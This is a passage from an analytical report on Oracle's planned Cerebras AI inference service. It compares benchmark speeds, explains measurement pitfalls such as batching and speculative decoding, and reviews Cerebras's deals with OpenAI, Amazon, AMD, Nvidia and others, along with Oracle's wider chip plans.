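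Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the firm tests each service every six hours, using prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and agent tasks that take several turns. The firm sends all requests from a Google data centre in the central United States under concurrent load, but does not give the number of simultaneous requests. The published figure averages the typical result of each run over five days, so it may not reveal a slow hour each afternoon.

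The testing firm forbids providers to recognise its test traffic and give it better service, for example by putting fewer users in a batch. It checks this by sending the same requests from separate anonymous accounts.

These tests compare the speed of services, which depends on more than their chips. A provider may be slow because it has too many customers for its machines, and Artificial Analysis counts a failed request as a speed of zero. DeepInfra, for instance, took 86 minutes per task, but it also failed 31.6% of requests, so its result is weak evidence about the speed of its processors.

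In older results from April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts Cerebras at 1,652 tokens per second, ahead of Eigen AI at 681 and SambaNova at 679. The Cerebras figure is almost the same as the 1,647 that He and colleagues projected with their own software, but the match is partly luck because the test conditions differed. *Token Arena* (2026), a May benchmark of AI services, records 2,988 tokens per second for the same model on Cerebras. Both live tests used prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Token Arena sent one request at a time, and a difference in load may explain some of the gap.

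The independent evidence covers very few models. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* page listed only gpt-oss-120B, at two reasoning settings. That model scored 4 on the firm's Intelligence Index, while Meta's low-priced Muse Ember scored 36 earlier in the month. Oracle's customers will probably want a more capable model, which may be larger and slower.

### Cerebras's own figures

In October 2024, Cerebras announced a speed of 2,100 tokens per second on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. In May 2025, it publicised an Artificial Analysis test in which its service produced 2,522 tokens per second from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model, compared with 1,038 for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. In August 2025, Cerebras claimed 3,000 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120B.

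The rise from 2,100 to 3,000 does not show that the machines improved, because the tests used different models. The 70-billion-weight Llama model uses all its weights for every token, whereas gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 5 billion.

Cerebras now promotes a lower speed for a much more capable model. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware. This is a maximum, and at launch only selected customers could use the service. The figure is still a better guide than any of the earlier records to what a large model might do on Oracle's machines.

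Er also describes two tests that Cerebras ran itself. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras answered the 2,500 very hard academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam in about 11 hours, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours. The two models ran in different agent software and may have written answers of different lengths, so the sevenfold difference is not a measurement of the hardware.

The other test is more useful because it used the same model on both sides. On GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks, the Cerebras version finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard one. According to He and colleagues, OpenAI advertised the fast version as up to 14 times as fast as standard processing. If the model ran 14 times as fast throughout the test, it accounted for about 88% of the original time, and other work, such as running software, accounted for 12%. That other work would take up nearly two-thirds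 of the time on the Cerebras version, so even an infinitely fast chip could cut the new total by only slightly more than a third.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Numerical precision varies between tests. The WaferLLM tests used 16 bits per weight, while gpt-oss-120B comes with most of its weights in a 4-bit format. Providers can also reduce a model's precision themselves, which is called quantization and may make the answers worse.

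Speculative decoding is another way to raise the speed, and it works by getting several tokens from one pass through the large model:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks the whole draft in one pass, much as it would read a prompt.
3. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects. It replaces that token with the large model's own choice, and the small model starts a new draft. If the large model accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token of its own.

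Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, regardless of the others, and the draft contains *k* tokens. The average yield is then:

**tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)**

A four-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per pass if *a* is 0.8, and 1.9 if *a* is 0.5, not counting the time spent writing the drafts. The same machine could therefore write predictable computer code much faster than unusual prose, which is why Artificial Analysis varies its prompts. Drafting also lets a GPU exceed the speed limit set by its memory bandwidth, because the GPU reads the weights once for several tokens. If the checking rule is correct, the large model's answers should be as good as they are without drafting.

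Speed also depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. In the WaferLLM tests, He and colleagues got 2,370 tokens per second from the 8-billion-weight model when the prompt and the answer were each 2,048 tokens long. When the answer was only 128 tokens long, the speed was 764 tokens per second, because reading the prompt took up more of the total time. Longer contexts also slow decode itself. With MeshRT, the speed of gpt-oss-20B fell gradually as the context grew to about 100,000 tokens.

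Firms also define speed differently. Until November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured speed from the arrival of the first token. It now measures from when it sends the request, so its older figures are not comparable with the new ones. Suppose two services each take one second to begin a 1,000-token answer, then generate 2,000 and 200 tokens per second. The first is ten times as fast under the old definition but only four times as fast under the new one, which gives speeds of about 667 and 167 tokens per second.

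Batching also affects the figures. On MeshRT, each user of gpt-oss-20B received 2,770 tokens per second in the fast setting and 910 in the high-output setting, where total throughput was nearly three times as high. A vendor can truthfully advertise the highest speed per user and the highest total throughput of the same machine, although no customer could get both at once.

### Missing results on cost and energy

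The best-known open test of AI hardware is MLPerf, in which companies submit results for a shared set of models under common rules. Cerebras was absent from the April 2026 round for inference, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Rißka) describes gains by AMD, Intel and Nvidia in the September round. In November the organisers published the first results of a new test, MLPerf Endpoints. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new system did more than ten times as much agent work per watt as its previous generation.

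Cerebras's absence leaves buyers without results for its machines under the rules its main competitors follow. But entry is voluntary, and Google did not submit its latest chips in April either, so the absence is not evidence that Cerebras's machines would do badly.

InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs, would give buyers more of the information they need. It measures throughput and estimates the cost per token at different speeds per user. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* reports 38,497 tokens per second per AMD GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second. No comparable measurements across speeds exist for Cerebras. Customers can see what Cerebras charges, but cannot tell whether the price covers the cost or how much cheaper the service could be at lower speeds.

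Energy estimates for the live service are therefore weak. *Token Arena* assumes that one wafer draws 23 kilowatts, runs at 70% utilisation and needs another 20% for cooling and other overheads. Dividing that power by 2,988 tokens per second gives 6.5 joules per token. The benchmark then reduces this to 0.18 joules because many users share the wafer.

That reduction implies a total of about 107,000 tokens per second from one wafer. MeshRT's best projection for the same model is 158,701 tokens per second from eight wafers, or about 20,000 per wafer. Even at 4 bits, the weights of gpt-oss-120B take up around 60 GB, so they would not fit on the single wafer in the calculation. The 0.18-joule figure is probably several times too low unless Cerebras's own software is much more efficient than MeshRT.

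### Whether the answers are equally good

A fast service is less useful if its answers are worse, and the same model can perform differently from one provider to another. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120B a set of competition mathematics problems through 11 providers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the results. Cerebras tied for first with a median score of 93.3%, and the lowest-scoring provider got 36.7%.

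A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a broader test, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. It gives equal weight to using software tools, answering hard academic questions and finding information in long documents. The firm runs the same model on its own machines (eight Nvidia B200 GPUs for gpt-oss-120B) and expresses each provider's score as a percentage of that result. In late November 2026, Cerebras scored 92%, Groq 90% and SambaNova 99%. Scores across all providers ranged from 78% for Google Vertex to 104% for Amazon Bedrock.

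The score of 92% does not necessarily mean that Cerebras hardware makes the model worse. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives each score a 95% confidence interval, and the firm treats a difference as real only if the whole interval lies on one side of 100%. Software can also cause a real shortfall, such as by misreading the model's requests to use a tool or cutting off a long document. Oracle may build that software itself, in which case neither the 92% nor the earlier tie for first would apply to its service.

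Differences in accuracy can also distort a speed test. Artificial Analysis found that endpoints with low scores generally produced fewer tokens per task, often because the provider limited the length of answers or the model reasoned less. These endpoints may finish sooner because they do less work.

### The test an Oracle customer should run

A customer choosing between Cerebras and GPUs in OCI in 2027 should send the same work to both. The GPU service should be the fastest that Oracle offers for the model, since an older one would flatter the wafers. Several things have to stay the same on both sides:

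- the model version, numerical precision, reasoning setting and sampling settings
- the prompts, which should come from the customer's own work and include its longest ones
- the maximum context and answer length
- the number of simultaneous requests, and whether the service has already stored the earlier parts of a conversation
- the OCI region and the hours of the test
- the start and end of the timing, preferably from sending the request to receiving the last token.

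Speculative decoding can stay on during a test because customers would normally use it, but the prompts must then resemble real work. Public benchmarks offer suitable designs. The test in Artificial Analysis' *System Load Test (AA-SLT) Methodology* starts with one request at a time, doubles the number of simultaneous requests every three minutes up to 64, then adds 64 at each step until total output stops rising. For agents, the AgentX test in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* replays long coding sessions, including the pauses between turns and the context that the model reuses.

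The customer should record the slowest 1% of responses as well as the median, since Oracle has promoted the service as "deterministic". The customer should also run the test for at least a week and repeat it later. Xie and colleagues found that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 originally gave users more than 100 tokens per second but later slowed to about 70.

Checking answer quality takes more data than checking speed. Suppose the model completes 60% of tasks on GPUs and 55% on Cerebras, roughly the 92% ratio that Artificial Analysis found. With 500 separate tasks on each side, the difference has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance could easily produce a five-point gap. With 2,000 tasks on each side, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

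The results will apply only to the kind of service the customer tested. A customer with a reserved cluster largely controls its load, but on a shared service, other customers' requests can slow the answers. A trial of a shared service in the quiet first weeks after launch would probably overstate the speed that users get later.

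## Case comparison: Cerebras machines in other companies' services

Cerebras has made agreements comparable to Oracle's with six other companies, and some of these are further along. By early December 2026, the agreements with OpenAI and AMD had each led to a running service, and Cerebras seems to operate the machines in both cases. Oracle, a large cloud provider, instead plans to offer Cerebras inference from its own data centres. Amazon announced this kind of service in March 2026 but has not yet opened it.

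| Partner | Owner of the Cerebras machines | Data centres | Seller of the service | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably Cerebras | Probably Cerebras's | OpenAI | Running |
| Amazon Web Services | Not disclosed | Amazon's | Amazon | Expected in the first quarter of 2027 |
| AMD | Cerebras | Cerebras's | Cerebras | Running |
| General Compute | General Compute, using borrowed money | Not disclosed | General Compute | Expected in the first quarter of 2027 |
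| Microsoft | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Revenue expected from the first quarter of 2027 |
| Nvidia | Cerebras in its own cloud, undisclosed elsewhere | Cerebras's and customers' | Cerebras in its own cloud | Cloud service due by the end of December, some customer deployments begun |
| Oracle | Not disclosed | Oracle's | Oracle | Planned for calendar year 2027 |

### OpenAI

Cerebras's agreement with OpenAI is the largest with a disclosed value. In its June results, Cerebras (2026) valued it at more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts over several years, or more than $26 million per megawatt. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion of working capital in January, while Oracle has not announced a similar loan.

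OpenAI appears to rent its Cerebras machines. According to Wallstreetcn's *Cerebras电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on Cerebras's August earnings call, finance chief Bob Komin attributed most of the quarter's growth in core revenue to the cloud business, driven mainly by OpenAI's expanding deployment and by other cloud customers. Cerebras reports sales of machines separately, as hardware revenue, so it probably owns and runs the machines OpenAI uses, while OpenAI sells the extra speed under its own name.

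By June, OpenAI and Cerebras had launched Codex-Spark, a model for interactive coding, at more than 1,000 tokens per second. By August, the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol had followed, at up to 750 tokens per second. Cerebras hardware was serving an OpenAI model within six months of the agreement, which is good evidence that the machines can run a demanding commercial product. It is weaker evidence about the contract as a whole, because Cerebras did not state in either quarter's highlights how much of the 750 megawatts was in use.

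### Amazon Web Services

Amazon and Cerebras said on 13 March 2026 that they would launch a service "in the next couple of months" (Amazon, 2026). Amazon would install CS-3 machines in its own data centres, use its Trainium chips for prefill, and connect the two with its own networking. It would sell the service through Amazon Bedrock, which developers use to send requests to models from many companies. Later in 2026, Amazon would also offer open models and its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware.

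Cerebras described the plan in a different order, and the partners did not seem to agree on which product customers would get first. In its statement, which appears in StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026), Cerebras put the open models and Nova first and described the pairing with Trainium as an additional project. It said the pairing would provide five times as much high-speed token capacity from the same amount of hardware.

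In August, Cerebras changed the date of the Bedrock launch to the first quarter of 2027, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cerebras Systems* (2026). That would be nine and a half to twelve and a half months after the original announcement. In its results highlights, Cerebras gave no reason for the change.

The engineering may have taken longer than expected. Amazon had promised that the Cerebras machines would have the same security and isolation between customers as the rest of its cloud, which relies on a system called Nitro. Cerebras does not have to fit its machines into another company's security system when it runs them in its own cloud. Cerebras may also have given OpenAI priority for its output, or Amazon may have been in no hurry.

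The size of Amazon's commitment is also unclear. According to Wallstreetcn, Cerebras's managers said on the August call that the company's $25.4 billion backlog included nothing from Amazon or other very large cloud companies. Amazon may not have placed firm orders by the end of June, or its contract may have left the amounts open. Oracle's agreement could be similar.

Amazon was still working with Cerebras in November. *Cerebras Launches Disaggregated Inference* (Talpade, 2026), a post on the Cerebras website, listed Amazon, General Compute, Fireworks AI and Gimlet Labs as early-access partners that already had the technology for splitting prefill from decode. Oracle was not on the list, which was not presented as complete.

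In March, Amazon described the disaggregated service as "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock". Cerebras has since offered disaggregated inference to other partners, so any exclusive right probably covers only the pairing with Trainium. It does not seem to prevent Oracle from using a similar design with other chips.

### AMD

Under the AMD agreement, Cerebras is to install its partner's machines in its own data centres. The two companies said on 23 July 2026 that Cerebras would use AMD's Helios racks for prefill, and that the combined service would open in Cerebras Cloud in the second half of the year.

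Cerebras kept to that schedule. On 17 November, Talpade reported that AMD GPUs were processing prompts for CS-3 machines in a production service. The post mentions AMD's Instinct GPUs, the family used in Helios, but not Helios itself, so Cerebras may have started with other AMD machines.

The post also contains the first measured result for a split service. On 14 November, Cerebras switched a shared gpt-oss-120B service from wafers alone to wafers and GPUs. Throughput per megawatt rose to five times its earlier level, and Talpade reported that token generation did not slow down. The July estimate of a fivefold gain came from modelling a different system, with a model of one trillion weights, so this measurement does not confirm it.

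The measurement covers only about four hours on one service, and the throughput of a live service depends partly on how many requests customers send. Talpade did not give the number of requests, the length of the prompts or the ratio of GPUs to wafers. A service with long prompts should gain more than one with short prompts, because the GPUs take more work off the wafers. The post also leaves out the time to the first token, which would include any delay in moving the KV cache.

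### General Compute and Microsoft

General Compute is a small cloud company that specialises in AI chips other than GPUs. On 29 September 2026, it announced that it would offer Cerebras inference from the first quarter of 2027, initially for coding agents. It finances, installs and operates the machines, and sells dedicated capacity to AI service providers, which can then offer Cerebras speeds without owning the hardware.

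General Compute had recently arranged to borrow up to $400 million from the lender Upper90, but did not say how much of this would go to Cerebras. The whole loan would buy less than 20 megawatts of wafers at Xie and colleagues' estimate of more than $20 million per megawatt, compared with OpenAI's 750 megawatts.

The company sells its capacity under service-level agreements, contracts that promise a standard of service, such as availability. Its record could eventually show how often a service running on Cerebras wafers fails.

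Much less is known about the Microsoft agreement. Cerebras disclosed it on 12 November with its third-quarter results, about a month after signing it. Feldman said he expected revenue from it in the first quarter of 2027 (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026) and promised details in 2027 (ServerNews, *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras*, 2026). Microsoft could rent the machines to its cloud customers or use them for its own products. If Microsoft is buying the hardware, Cerebras could record revenue months before any customer can use a service.

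Wheatley noted that Cerebras's backlog had risen only slightly, to $26 billion, which did little to settle concerns that the deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft are small. But this figure is for the end of September, so it does not reflect the size of the Microsoft deal, which Microsoft signed in October. It may not reflect the size of the Oracle deal either, which the companies announced on 27 October.

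### The Nvidia agreement

Cerebras and Nvidia did not disclose the financial terms of their 1 December 2026 agreement, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026).

The first version uses Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks for prefill and Cerebras CS-3 machines for decode. Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source software for running inference across many machines, coordinates the two. It schedules requests and chooses where to send them based partly on where earlier caches are stored. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), a Cerebras program called KVPortal runs on the Nvidia GPUs and sends each KV cache to the CS-3s over Ethernet. KVPortal uses remote direct memory access, in which one machine writes directly into another's memory.

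Nvidia also described a reference design, a standard plan for data centre operators that want to connect the two kinds of machine in one cluster.

An operator still has to decide how many of each machine to install. Voltgrid News gives power ratings of 135 kilowatts for a GB300 rack built by Lenovo and 55 kilowatts for a rack of two CS-3s. One megawatt could supply either one GB300 rack and 15 Cerebras racks (30 wafers) or three GB300 racks and ten Cerebras racks (20 wafers). These figures leave out power for networks and the building's cooling. The second arrangement would suit a service whose customers send long documents and want short answers. The companies have not published a recommended ratio.

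Nvidia and Cerebras have not published a speed or power figure for their combined system. Cerebras measured the fivefold gain in November with AMD GPUs, and GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) points out that there is no equivalent result for Nvidia's GPUs.

Cerebras expects to offer the Nvidia version in its own cloud by the end of December. The companies said deployments had begun in customers' data centres but did not name the customers. Their roadmap for 2027 adds Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5. They are also exploring whether to use NVLink Fusion, which extends Nvidia's fast connections between chips to other companies' processors, and MGX, Nvidia's open design for racks.

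### What the Nvidia design could mean for Oracle

None of the three companies, Oracle, Cerebras or Nvidia, is known to have said that OCI will use this design. It would suit Oracle, though, because Oracle already runs many Nvidia GPUs and could add Cerebras machines for decode instead of building a separate service in which wafers do everything. Cerebras's managers made this argument about GPU owners in general in August, according to Wallstreetcn. They said that customers would not have to replace all their existing equipment, and that this could open a much larger market to Cerebras.

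Some of the software is in place too. Nvidia's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and OCI Boost AI Inference Performance for Cloud Customers* describes how the major cloud providers have built Dynamo into their managed Kubernetes services, which run customers' programs across many machines. Customers can already use Dynamo to spread inference over GB200 and GB300 racks. Oracle would still have to add support for Cerebras machines.

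The design requires GPUs and Cerebras machines to be in the same cluster, so existing GPUs elsewhere could not prepare prompts for a wafer. The building also needs suitable cooling. According to Voltgrid News, each CS-3 takes 100 litres of deionised water per minute, and a rack of two still gives off some of its heat to the air, while a GB300 rack is fully liquid-cooled. Oracle might find it easier to build new clusters than to fit Cerebras machines between GPUs that customers have already rented.

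Oracle also has alternatives. Talpade wrote that partners can choose their own chips for prefill, and Oracle has announced plans to offer AMD chips. Partners can take a complete software package from Cerebras, meant for those in a hurry, or only the decode software, which gives them more control but requires them to supply the rest.

Nvidia is a competitor in this market as well as a partner. Its Vera Rubin platform includes the Groq 3 LPU, according to StorageReview. The LPU is a processor designed for fast inference, so Oracle could in principle buy machines for both stages from Nvidia and do without Cerebras.

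### From announcement to service

The table compares how long the partners took, or expect to take, to open a service. It leaves out Microsoft because Cerebras has given a date only for revenue.

| Partner | Announced | Date first given | Actual or latest expected date | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2026 | From 2026, in stages | First model running by June 2026 | Under 6 months |
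| Amazon Web Services | 13 March 2026 | About May 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | 9½ to 12½ months |
| AMD | 23 July 2026 | Second half of 2026 | Running by 14 November 2026 | Under 4 months |
| General Compute | 29 September 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Unchanged | 3 to 6 months |
| Nvidia, in Cerebras Cloud | 1 December 2026 | By the end of 2026 | Unchanged | Up to 1 month |
| Oracle | 27 October 2026 | Calendar year 2027 | Unchanged | 2 to 14 months |

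The two services that have opened did so fairly quickly, and Cerebras probably controlled the machines and the buildings in both. The only one known to have missed its date depends on Amazon's data centres, chips, network and security system. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a service would plausibly take longer when another company has to fit Cerebras machines into its own cloud.

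If Oracle took as long as Amazon now expects to take, it would open its service between mid-August and mid-November 2027, still within its plan. But if Amazon's launch slipped to the end of May 2027, the same interval would take Oracle into January 2028, past its plan.

Oracle could be quicker, because Cerebras now has software and a reference design that it did not have ready for partners in March. It could also be slower if it waits for the CS-5 or has to compete with OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft for machines. The announcement date is a rough starting point, since companies can announce a deal at any stage of their negotiations. Cerebras and Microsoft, for example, had signed theirs a month before they announced it.

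### How closely the cases resemble Oracle's plan

Among the cases with any detail, Amazon's is the closest match to Oracle's plan. Both companies are large cloud providers with many kinds of customer, and Dina reports that Oracle, like Amazon, will run the machines in its own data centres. Amazon disclosed much more at the start, including the generation of Cerebras machine, the chips for prefill, some of the models and how customers would buy the service. Amazon still missed its first date, so Oracle's lack of detail is not in itself a reason to expect a delay.

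General Compute offers customers dedicated capacity, as Oracle does with its Dedicated AI Clusters. It is much smaller than Oracle, but it may be the better guide to this way of selling the service. The cloud company has to find customers for machines it has already paid for, as Oracle would if it bought its Cerebras machines.

The OpenAI case is the best evidence about the hardware but weaker evidence about Oracle's business. OpenAI can adapt a few of its own models to the wafers and decide which users get them. Oracle will probably have to offer models from several developers to customers whose needs it cannot predict. The trials Cerebras reported in June are more relevant. Some business customers were trying Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and Artificial Analysis measured its speed at close to 1,000 tokens per second. But a trial for selected customers does not show how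 the model would perform on a busy public service.

Microsoft may turn out to be the nearest equivalent of all, or it may want the machines only for its own products.

### What six agreements cannot prove

Most of what outsiders know about these agreements comes from the companies that signed them, which have little reason to publicise failed negotiations or trials that ended without an order. A list of announced agreements therefore can't show what proportion of Cerebras's prospective partners end up with a working service.

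All six cases also depend on the same supplier, and most on the same machine, so they are not independent. A shortage of wafers or a fault in KVPortal could delay Amazon, General Compute and Oracle at once, which makes their separate schedules less reassuring than they seem. The number of agreements is poor evidence of demand from the services' users, because a cloud provider can add a few machines at modest cost to see whether anyone wants them.

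None of the partners has published its costs, how much of the time its machines are busy or how often they fail. An on-time launch at Amazon would not provide those figures, but customers could then measure speed, price and context limits on Cerebras machines in a large cloud, possibly several months before Oracle opens its service.

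## Case comparison: Oracle's other AI chips and its record of delivery

Oracle will have to fit Cerebras machines into a business that already runs several other makers' processors and plans to add more. In the last week of October 2026, it described plans for hardware from at least six other suppliers. Its plans for Nvidia and Google hardware are far larger than any it has disclosed for Cerebras. Oracle has a fairly good recent record of getting new hardware running, but nearly all the evidence concerns GPUs.

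### The plans Oracle described in the same week

The table is based mainly on Oracle's review of its announcements in a Chinese article, CBINEWS's *打造 Oracle Cloud Infrastructure 的下一个十年* (2026). A dash marks a detail missing from that review.

| Hardware | Available | Quantity | Intended use | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Now | Several gigawatts | Training, inference and agents | Firm for the present service, a plan for the expansion |
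| Google TPUs | From 2027 | Gigawatt scale over several years | Demanding training and inference | "Will be available" in the joint release, a plan in the review |
| Cerebras | Calendar year 2027 | – | Inference where response time matters | A plan |
| SambaNova SN50 | – | – | Inference, chiefly for AI labs | A plan |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | – | – | OpenAI's own inference | A plan |
| Intel Diamond Rapids | – | – | General computing | Part of a planned multiyear collaboration |

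The Nvidia racks are the only AI processors in the table that customers can already rent. Each rack combines 72 Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that direct the GPUs' work. Oracle also rents out the Vera CPU on its own (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*). Oracle plans to add a smaller machine with eight Rubin GPUs, according to TMTPost's *英伟达与甲骨文扩大AI基础设施合作，Vera Rubin系统部署规模将达数吉瓦级*. The expansion to several gigawatts has yet to happen, despite the 24/7 Wall St. headline *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026).

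"Multi-gigawatt" means at least two gigawatts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Vera Rubin systems can bring in up to $40 billion per gigawatt, as Nellis noted, so two gigawatts could be worth up to $80 billion to Nvidia. Cerebras is too small to supply anything comparable in 2027. Analysts expect its revenue that year to be almost $3 billion, which would buy less than 150 megawatts of machines at Xie and colleagues' estimate of more than $20 million per megawatt. Even if Oracle bought all of them, they would draw less than a tenth as much power as two gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The comparison is rough because the Nvidia expansion may take years.

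Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) for AI work and had not previously supplied them to another very large cloud provider, according to Deutscher's *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (2026). Google and Oracle have not disclosed the capacity, the price or the TPU models, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026), so Cerebras is not the only supplier whose details are missing. But Oracle gave an eventual scale for the TPUs and none for Cerebras, which adds a little to the evidence against a very large Cerebras order.

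Cerebras therefore looks like a specialised option alongside Oracle's much larger commitment to Nvidia, and it will compete with other inference chips. OpenAI, Cerebras's most important known customer, will have its own inference chip, Jalapeño, in Oracle's data centres. OpenAI developed the chip with the chip designer Broadcom and said in August that it could run some open models 1.5 times as fast as competing chips. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD, which also supplies Oracle, is buying Taalas, a designer of chips for fast inference. Intel's Diamond Rapids is a CPU and does not compete with Cerebras.

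Oracle also wrote that its SambaNova and Cerebras plans build on its deployment of inference machines from Positron, another start-up. This helps explain Magouyrk's remark in March about Cerebras and a second start-up, which Dolphin Research also identifies as Positron. He may have been right about Positron but premature about Cerebras.

### Why Oracle wants several kinds of chip

Oracle's stated reason is customer choice. Thiagarajan said that "different AI workloads have different compute needs" and that customers can choose hardware according to performance, throughput and cost. In its review, Oracle also stressed "fungibility", meaning the ability to use the same computing power for different models and kinds of work. Cerebras fits the argument about choice better than the one about fungibility, because Oracle plans to use the machines only for inference.

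Oracle's descriptions of its hardware don't help customers much in choosing between its services. Thiagarajan called the Cerebras option "deterministic", but Oracle also claims "deterministic performance" for the network that connects its Nvidia GPUs. A customer would need response times from both services to know whether they differ in this respect.

A wish to give customers more choice also doesn't explain some of the agreements well. Oracle intends Jalapeño to expand OpenAI's own inference capacity, so other customers may never be able to choose it. SambaNova's machines are for AI labs, according to *SambaNova and Oracle Collaborate to Bring High-Performance Inference to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* (2026). In both cases Oracle seems to be responding to what a few large customers want. The Cerebras plan could have started the same way, since AI labs are among its intended customers. Oracle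 has not named any customer for the Cerebras machines, but if one lab reserved most of them, smaller customers would have little to rent.

Another possible reason is a shortage of computing capacity. In March, Magouyrk told analysts that demand was outpacing supply (Fortune, 2026). *오라클, 오픈AI와 협력 확대…AI 칩 공급망도 다변화* (강, 2026), a Korean report from the October conference, described the wider range of chips as part of Oracle's response to surging demand. LeMagIT's *Oracle AI World 2026* (2026) described Oracle as installing every accelerator on the market while computing time was reportedly starting to run short at Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

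Cerebras could ease a shortage of chips, because its wafers do not use the stacked memory that GPUs need. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in November that her company has to secure that memory along with silicon wafers and packaging. But a new supplier does not help much if Oracle is short of electricity or buildings, because Cerebras computers would take up capacity that Oracle could otherwise use for Nvidia's.

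Oracle may also want a stronger position when it negotiates with Nvidia, though it did not give this as a reason. At $40 billion per gigawatt, a 1% discount would save $400 million for each gigawatt. According to Nellis, Oracle is already replacing some of Nvidia's networking chips with its own Acceleron chips. TPUs would give Oracle more leverage than Cerebras machines, because they can handle both training and inference and Oracle plans to install them on a large scale. Cerebras could put pressure on Nvidia's prices mainly where customers want very fast answers.

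Oracle may be offering Cerebras computers to meet demand from AI labs or to ease a shortage of computing. Both explanations are at least as plausible as a wish to give customers more choice, and all three could be partly true. The motive matters to ordinary customers because Oracle has reason to publish a price and open the service broadly if it wants to widen choice, but it could meet one lab's demand through a private contract.

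### The 50,000 AMD chips

Oracle's promise to deploy 50,000 AMD MI450 GPUs is a clearer test of its record because it included a start date. AMD and Oracle said the deployment would begin in the third quarter of 2026 and expand from 2027 (AMD, 2025). The chips come in AMD's Helios racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, so the full order would fill about 695 racks.

With its results for the second quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) listed Oracle among the companies deploying Helios. According to Kovar, Su told analysts on 3 November that AMD had started shipping the MI455X, the GPU now used in Helios racks, in volume during the third quarter. She added that customers including Oracle had "brought their first Helios racks online quickly". She did not say when Oracle's first rack came online, but it was running by 3 November, so the deployment started on time or at most about five weeks late.

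It is much less clear how much of the order was running. Su's description would fit even ten racks, which would contain 720 GPUs, or 1.4% of the 50,000. She expected Helios deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter across all of AMD's customers, not just at Oracle. She also said customers were running their latest models on Helios, but this does not show that anyone could rent the racks through OCI.

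Neither Oracle nor AMD is known to have published a count of the GPUs in operation. In its November review, Oracle mentioned AMD only for CPUs and networking chips. This suggests a small deployment, since tens of thousands of working GPUs would have merited a mention, but the evidence is weak because the review was mainly about new products. The original promise had no completion date, so Oracle could take until 2028 to install the last of the 50,000 GPUs without formally missing a deadline.

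### Zettascale10 and the pace of construction

On the day of the AMD announcement, Oracle (2025) introduced Zettascale10, a design for linking up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs across several data centres. Oracle was already taking orders and said the service would be available in the second half of 2026. It was using the design first at a site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI.

By late October 2026, OpenAI had trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on an OCI cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to 24/7 Wall St. This is good evidence that Oracle can run a very large cluster for a demanding customer, but weaker evidence about Zettascale10, because the cluster may use an earlier design and 100,000 GPUs are an eighth of the advertised maximum. Oracle advertised "up to 800,000" GPUs, which does not commit it to any particular size, and the promised half-year runs until the end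 of December. As of early December, Oracle is not known to have announced a cluster near the maximum, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has fully kept this promise.

The Information (2026) reported in March that Oracle had passed up a chance to lease more capacity at the Abilene campus, and that Microsoft was in advanced talks to take hundreds of megawatts there. The decision shows that Oracle will give up a possible site even while expanding quickly. It concerned additional space, so it is not evidence that Zettascale10 was late.

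Oracle has been building quickly overall. Magouyrk said in March that 90% of the more than 400 megawatts Oracle delivered in the previous quarter was on or ahead of schedule. From June to August, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts, about twice as much. These figures come from Oracle, and the 90% figure doesn't show how late the rest was or whether Oracle had revised the schedules along the way.

### How much carries over to Cerebras

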